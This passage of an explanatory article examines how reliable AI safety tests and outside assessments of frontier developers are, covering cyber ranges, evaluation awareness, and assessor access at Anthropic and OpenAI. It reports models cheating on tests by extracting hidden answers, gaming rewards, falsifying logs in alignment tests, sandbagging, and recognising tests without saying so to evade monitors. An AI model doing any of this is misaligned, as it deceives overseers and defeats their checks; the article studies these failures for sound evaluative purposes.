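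Three successes in ten attempts give an exact 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for the model's true success rate. At 7%, three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be just as unlikely. The range is wide, but this hardly affects the main conclusion, because even at 7%, an attacker with ten tries would have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

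The width of the interval matters much more when people compare models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That is double the earlier version's success rate, but the interval for the new result is about 26% to 88%. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, their results over 10 attempts each would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before, which is better evidence that it was stronger.

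### What a second test adds

The probability that a model is unsafe also depends on how likely it was to be unsafe before the test, so none of these figures gives that probability. As an invented example, suppose 10% of models like this one are unsafe, and a test catches 80% of unsafe models and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe models, 855 pass. So 20 of the 875 models that pass are unsafe, and a pass reduces the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3%.

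Suppose every model that passed takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. It catches 16 of the remaining 20 unsafe models, and the probability that a passing model is unsafe falls from 2.3% to 0.5%. But if both tests have the same blind spots, the same 20 unsafe models pass again, and the probability stays at 2.3% even though each model has passed two tests.

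Developers and outside evaluators may miss the same problems. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that they increasingly use the same automated auditing tools. In one such tool, Petri, an AI model invents a scenario and simulates everything the tested model interacts with. If a developer and an outside evaluator both use Petri, a model that recognises its scenarios as artificial could pass both audits. An outside evaluator who repeats the developer's tests can still catch mistakes in how the developer ran them, but one who uses a different method will probably add more.

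The other assumptions also affect the result. If half of such models were unsafe before testing, a single pass would leave a 17% chance that the model is unsafe. Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely a new frontier model is to be unsafe before testing. It's also hard to measure what share of unsafe models a test would catch, because testers would need a set of models already known to be unsafe in the relevant way.

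### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, and testers who do it poorly will miss more of the dangerous models. If the test in the illustration caught only 20% of unsafe models, a pass would reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 8.6%.

UK AISI accepts some weakness of this kind. On its suite of shorter cyber tasks, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and gives the model only simple software to work with. This keeps results comparable over time, but UK AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. On the network ranges, the limit was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money could presumably have got more out of the model.

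The ranges are also easier to attack than many real networks, because they have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The success rate could therefore be too low for a well-funded attacker on a weak network and too high for anyone attacking a strong one. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

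It was similarly careful about interpreting failure. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. But the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed very little about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that had treated the first failure as proof that the model couldn't carry out such attacks would have had to withdraw that claim, even without releasing a new model.

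### A biology trial with too few successes

A high score on a written biology test may not mean that a model would help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

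Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

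The researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. The AI group also got further into the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

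The trial makes a very large benefit to ordinary novices unlikely, but its results are compatible with both no benefit and a doubling of the success rate. A developer therefore can't use the 5.2% and 6.6% to show that the models gave no help, and a critic can't use the 1.4 to show that they did. How such a result should affect a release depends on who bears the risk when the evidence is unclear.

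The result also can't be assumed to hold for later models or more skilled users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial is still useful evidence that written tests can overstate how much a model helps beginners. Models had been outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

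### Scoring and faulty tests

Sometimes a test's result depends on how testers count what they observed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

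| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each method has a flaw. Scoring a stolen answer as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown, but scoring it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

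METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test provided very little evidence for it.

Bugs in the test environments made some of Sol's cheating possible. Faulty tests can also give misleading results without any cheating. A wrong answer key can mark correct answers as failures, and a set-up mistake can shift a whole set of scores, which is why OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's results on HealthBench. A test can also become too easy. UK AISI had only six cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and few measurements of how long people take to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even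 with the token limit, so the suite could no longer measure the full extent of the model's abilities.

### Models that recognise a test

All these problems would exist even if models behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes it doubtful that they do.

During part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI reported this in September 2025 and discussed it again in a 2026 post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. This part of the training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and did not include alignment tests, so the rise was not simply due to familiarity with them. OpenAI also found that reasoning about being tested affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

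One of the tests gives the model a strong incentive to falsify a log. Late in capabilities training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of attempts, and in 54.9% it reasoned about outside oversight or how its answer would be graded. The version OpenAI released misbehaved in 0.7% of attempts and reasoned about oversight or grading in 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the test. A tester who saw only the final results would record a pass in either case, and OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish the two.

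Later models give more reason to suspect that a model can recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When UK AISI asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer that counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that test awareness had fallen.

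Many models seem able to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The study measured what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question on their own or whether they act on the answer.

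A model's awareness that it may be in a test could bias the results in either direction. It may behave well because it thinks someone is checking its alignment, or badly because it thinks the scenario is fake and nobody will get hurt. Both possibilities came up when researchers tried to reproduce a security incident at UK AISI in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models tested considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated, so the results could overstate how often the models would attack real services.

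The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. On hazardous tasks in *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24% of the time when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and 39% of the time when it did not. This is only a correlation, and the most blatantly dangerous tasks might prompt both suspicion and refusals. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that it was expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the models' answers.

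Models may also respond to who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities while keeping the tasks the same. When the user was identified as a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would in an ethical dilemma. The drop was larger for some individuals, such as Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic. With her, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

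In a smaller comparison of 24 models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, though the drop was statistically significant for only 16. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so monitors that read the reasoning would miss the effect. These shifts are mostly small, and the study did not find that they were harmful. But a safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may see slightly different behavior than a stranger would, and tests that use invented people may not show how the model treats real ones.

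A clean result can therefore be harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide it. This argument risks leaving no result that could count in a model's favour. METR avoids that by saying that deep access to the developer's internal systems would help, though testers don't have this access in an ordinary evaluation before release.

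### How far the remedies work

The most direct response to evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues modified Petri so that, before each move in the simulation, a copy of the tested model criticises the possible moves and chooses the one most like real use. They then showed the tested model transcripts of an audit and a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The new method raised the rate at which the audit was picked from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the more capable Opus 4.8, so most audits were still easy to recognise.

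Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the original audits made the harm obvious. In more realistic versions of those audits, it sometimes went along with the same kind of harm when it came up gradually within routine work, often after noting the problem in its own reasoning. So the refusals in the original audits were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. However, the more realistic audits tended to drift away from what the testers wanted to examine. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing power to run longer audits instead, they found more concerning behaviour, but the scenarios were less realistic.

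An easier check is to compare how often a model mentions a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The developer of a model called Beam did this, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records similar rates in both settings, except in jailbreak tests. That is mildly reassuring, but the check misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also objects to using such totals, on the grounds that different beliefs about a test affect behaviour differently. The total could fall without any change in the beliefs that affect behaviour most.

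Reading a model's internal activity could in principle reveal unstated suspicions that it is being tested. To check this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting the recognition from internal activity before the sign appeared, and none consistently did better than chance. The trained model mostly recognised exam-style questions, producing the sign for 99.7% of questions in one general-knowledge test but only 5% of requests in a standard test of harmful behaviour. The methods might do better on other kinds of recognition, but developers can't yet rely on them to show that a model was unaware of being tested.

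OpenAI has had more success starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. The new model mentioned tests about as rarely as models do in real use. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

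The method was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming rewards that was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think better engineering could fix.

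Sample size still limits what a passed test proves. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high takes about 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour, and a catastrophic act could be much rarer. The conversations also come from users of a less capable model, so they may not include what a skilled attacker would ask of the new one.

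Outside assessors generally can't get these conversations because they are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead and found that the predictions were weaker but still informative.

Experts disagree about how much to rely on samples of real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. The OpenAI work by Williams and colleagues partly answers this objection by showing that their method would have revealed calculator hacking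 before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But the objection still holds for dangers that ordinary users never trigger, which seem to require deliberately constructed tests.

Williams and colleagues also repeat their measurements after release and compare the results with their forecasts. If developers published those comparisons for every model, outsiders could begin to estimate how often the tests miss a problem. Without such a record, figures like the 80% in the two-test illustration are guesses.

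## How an outside assessment is set up

To find out how often a developer's tests miss a problem, an outside assessor has to negotiate for records that only the developer has. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on what the assessor will examine, what it may see, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. A reader who doesn't know those terms can easily mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

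The terms of outside assessments changed quickly in 2026. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. By October, METR had an arrangement with Anthropic that let the company remove information from a report but not block its publication.

### What the two sides have to agree

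An outside assessment starts with choosing the question it will try to answer. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them. It will look at whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. These are much better questions than whether OpenAI's models are "safe", because evidence could settle them. But they leave a lot out. Even if Apollo got reassuring answers to all four, readers still wouldn't know, for example, whether the same models help people make weapons.

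The assessor also needs criteria for judging what it finds. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI doing AI research, and judged its main claims on three criteria, including whether Anthropic had provided adequate information. That part of the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised in public. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out, so the review does not imply approval of that choice.

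Time and staff limit what an assessor can check, even when the company cooperates. METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, which seems reasonable for one difficult question (how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research) but would be very little for examining the whole company.

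Developers worry about leaks, with some reason, because an assessor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a substantial bill. Two months later, METR caught attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Having assessors work on the developer's premises and devices reduces this risk, but it also gives the developer control of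 the equipment they use.

The two sides' interests conflict most over publication. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 allowed assessors to use their work for research, but only if OpenAI approved each publication in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work product. One excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by it would have needed permission to explain the conditions it had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several critical findings were published under these terms, but readers could not tell whether others had gone unpublished.

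Finally, the two sides need a way to settle disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest example. Transluce first raises a disagreement over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will get the full report, including anything OpenAI has removed from the public version. In an urgent case, the committee's copy could matter more than the public one, because the board can reverse a decision to deploy.

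### What each level of access can reveal

For most of the short history of this work, outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. A harmful answer shows that the model can produce one, but a tester who gets none may not have found the right wording, and has no very efficient way to search for it.

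Casper and colleagues described two further kinds of access, white-box and outside-the-box. White-box access lets assessors work with the model's weights and internal activity. They can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use that to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This helps assessors work out why a problem occurs and where else to look. To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggested measures such as having auditors work in secure environments on the company's site. Anthropic and OpenAI began to arrange something similar two years later.

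Assessors can benefit from more access than queries alone, even without full access to the weights. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, and the raw chain of thought. The railfree version helps a tester distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal. OpenAI says the raw chain of thought has allowed assessors to identify deliberate underperformance that might not otherwise be visible. However, the tests of unstated evaluation awareness showed that a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour.

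Documents let an assessor examine the company's argument as well as the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic shared some unredacted internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

A private document can also be less confident than the public one based on it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. The public statement wasn't false, but an assessor who could read only that version would have missed how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of two.

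Document review is limited because the company chooses the documents. Suppose a developer claims that monitors cover every coding agent its staff use. A tester with only the public model can't check this, and someone reviewing documents can confirm only that a policy requires it. An assessor inside the company could look at the monitoring records, notice a week with no entries and ask an engineer what happened. Nobody would have known to include that week's records in a document review. This is the best argument for having assessors work inside the company, but it holds only if they can follow up on things they weren't originally sent to examine.

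Because more access does not automatically justify more confidence in an audit, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommended the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An assessor with a desk at the company, a company laptop and helpful colleagues could still fall well short of the highest level, because most of what the assessor learns depends on those colleagues being honest and the records being complete.

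### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October 2026, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

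The company has three tiers of access, as CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported the same day:

- In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started here, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, and the evaluator may challenge them in public.
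- The top tier adds access close to an employee's, with similar publication rights. Only METR has it.

METR's six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but Anthropic chose METR, which has no power to make the company do anything, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

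These terms also had to be negotiated. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. One difficulty is that assessors often need the information a company most wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, to judge the model's risks.

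### Redactions, and what METR wants disclosed

METR published its proposal for how assessments should work on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. Private interviews matter because an employee may not raise a problem while a manager is listening. A right to timely publication stops a company from holding back a report until it is too late to use it to question a release.

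Under METR's approach, the assessor may state whether the company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Without this statement, readers of a reassuring report can't tell whether the company removed nothing or removed the most important evidence. This works best when the assessor includes the statement in every report, even those with no redactions, because otherwise readers won't know what its absence means.

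METR soon had to use this right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, and people worried about the speed of AI development might even share it. But the redactions left the public without most of the evidence needed to check METR's conclusions.

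Anthropic's description of its redaction rights also doesn't quite match METR's. In October, the company wrote that it could require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the post. The difference may be due to timing, because METR began that assessment in August, and nine of its eleven weeks fell before the October announcement. The categories may also be wider in practice than "narrow" suggests. METR's next report from inside Anthropic should help show which explanation is right.

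Disclosure also has limits. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. Readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much it mattered, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro quotes the company's offer of access to some of the same internal resources its researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Each organisation gets the parts of this that OpenAI and the assessor agree its work needs, so the four arrangements differ a good deal:

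- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will study covert subversion, with access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. It can talk to approved employees and plans two public reports.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and OpenAI will provide researchers who can explain the context. Transluce controls what it writes, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about internal-only models.
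- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second and broader assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

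Goodfire's work is closer to contracted research than to independent assessment, as thezvi points out in a commentary on the programme. The other three will reach their own conclusions, but about fairly small parts of OpenAI's work. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. This restriction is awkward because some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened inside the companies, before release, where outsiders have the least information. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, it may be able to tell only OpenAI and its board committee. It can at least report which access it asked for, which requests OpenAI turned down, and how that affected its conclusions.

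Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule is reasonable because people misremember things and an offhand remark is poor evidence, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in what employees know. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

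The table below compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's terms come from its own announcement, thezvi, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio carried. METR's terms come from Infobae and CNA reports in October.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
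| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Models and records | Internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
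| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues, outside the excluded categories | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Predefined categories, which Anthropic calls narrow | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
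| Comment on the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |

The two arrangements are more alike on publication than the public argument suggests. In both, the company can remove evidence and the assessor can tell readers that it did. They differ more in how the assessor gets information. METR can presumably learn of a problem in ordinary conversation with someone Anthropic did not nominate. According to NPR, if an employee who is not on OpenAI's list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. This requirement might well deter an employee with a real concern from contacting Apollo.

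### Whether the pilots keep Sam Altman's promise

On 12 September, after Anthropic had promised to bring in evaluators with employee-like access, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Critics including Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, think the November programme falls short. She told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. None of the four can use the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

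thezvi adds that none of the four pilots examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. The planned follow-up by Transluce would cover some of this, since it includes how test results inform release decisions, but the two sides haven't settled the details. He also notices that OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In his view the pilots plausibly do satisfy the accord.

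OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

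The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with small pilots, but Anthropic gave METR much more access despite the same lack of standards. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is working towards it slowly. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom thezvi quotes, called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. If the 2027 assessments bring broader access and freer conversations with staff, it will seem more likely that OpenAI is still working towards the promise.

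The pilots are a clear improvement on what OpenAI offered a year earlier. Under the 2025 contract terms, an assessor needed written approval to publish and might not have been free to describe its own agreement, whereas Apollo and Transluce can both explain their conditions in public. A team of six is also more likely to reach a firm conclusion about one narrow claim than about a whole company. But the company has a say in which claims the assessors examine, so a series of good, narrow assessments could still miss whatever it would rather not discuss.

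### The dismissal of three researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to NPR, one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack.

According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, and outside assessments would quickly become impossible if developers couldn't trust their staff to keep to the agreed limits.

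The three researchers' public statements are mostly about OpenAI's promise on access, and all three said they were worried that the company was retreating from it. Mikita Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked his colleagues why these talks were necessary, given what Altman had already promised in public, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote that the promise now looked like an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly back away from.

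The two accounts could both be true, because OpenAI's is about what the researchers did with information and the researchers' is about what the company did with its promise. Public information doesn't establish whether the researchers broke a rule, or whether OpenAI would have treated the same conduct more leniently in another setting.

thezvi argues that employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information-sharing are likely to say less to assessors when unsure what the rules permit, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. A short written list of forbidden subjects, with everything else open, would reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic's stated rule for METR is close to this, while OpenAI's list of approved people leaves employees unsure whom they may talk to and what they may say.

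### A checklist for reading a published assessment

These questions apply to any published assessment, whether a two-page summary in a system card or a long report from inside a company. If the assessor doesn't answer one of them, it's safer to treat the answer as unknown than to assume it is favorable.

- Which claim did the assessor examine, and for which model, version and period? A result for a released model may not hold for the one the company's staff are using.
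- Who chose the question and the criteria? If the developer did, look for important risks that nobody asked about.
- Which versions of the model could the assessor use? Without a version that has fewer safeguards, a failed attack says little about the model's underlying abilities.
- Did the assessor see original records, or summaries that the company wrote for it?
- Which requests for access did the company refuse, and did the assessor explain how the refusals affected its conclusions?
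- Could the assessor talk privately to employees it had chosen, and could it use what they said?
- How many people did the work, and for how long?
- Could the company block the report, delay it or remove material? If it removed any, did the main conclusion depend on that material?
- Did anyone with the power to stop a deployment receive the full version, and did they receive it before the decision?
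- Who paid for the work, and who chose the assessor?
- What did the assessor say it could not establish? An assessment with no such list is more likely to be incomplete than to have answered everything.

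## Whether an assessor can stay independent of the company it assesses

An assessor with the right to publish an unwelcome finding may still have reasons not to publish it. NPR reported in September 2026 that outside evaluators have far less power than the companies they examine and no common rules on conflicts of interest. Evaluators can become dependent on a developer that chooses them, pays them, controls their access to its next model, or employs people they have come to like.

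### How an honest assessor can be too kind

A developer's choice of assessor can affect a finding even if nobody lies. Suppose five competent assessors were given the same evidence, and two would conclude that a model's safeguards are inadequate. If the developer knows roughly how strict each assessor is, it can hire one of the other three. The public then gets an honest report that the safeguards are adequate, but doesn't learn that two of the five assessors would have disagreed.

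Payment has a more gradual effect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that an assessor can come to rely on repeat contracts from one company. Its staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or later take a job at one they have assessed. Assessors with these ties can write nothing false and still investigate a narrower question or stop too early. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, on what an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder: "Is my business going to dry up?"

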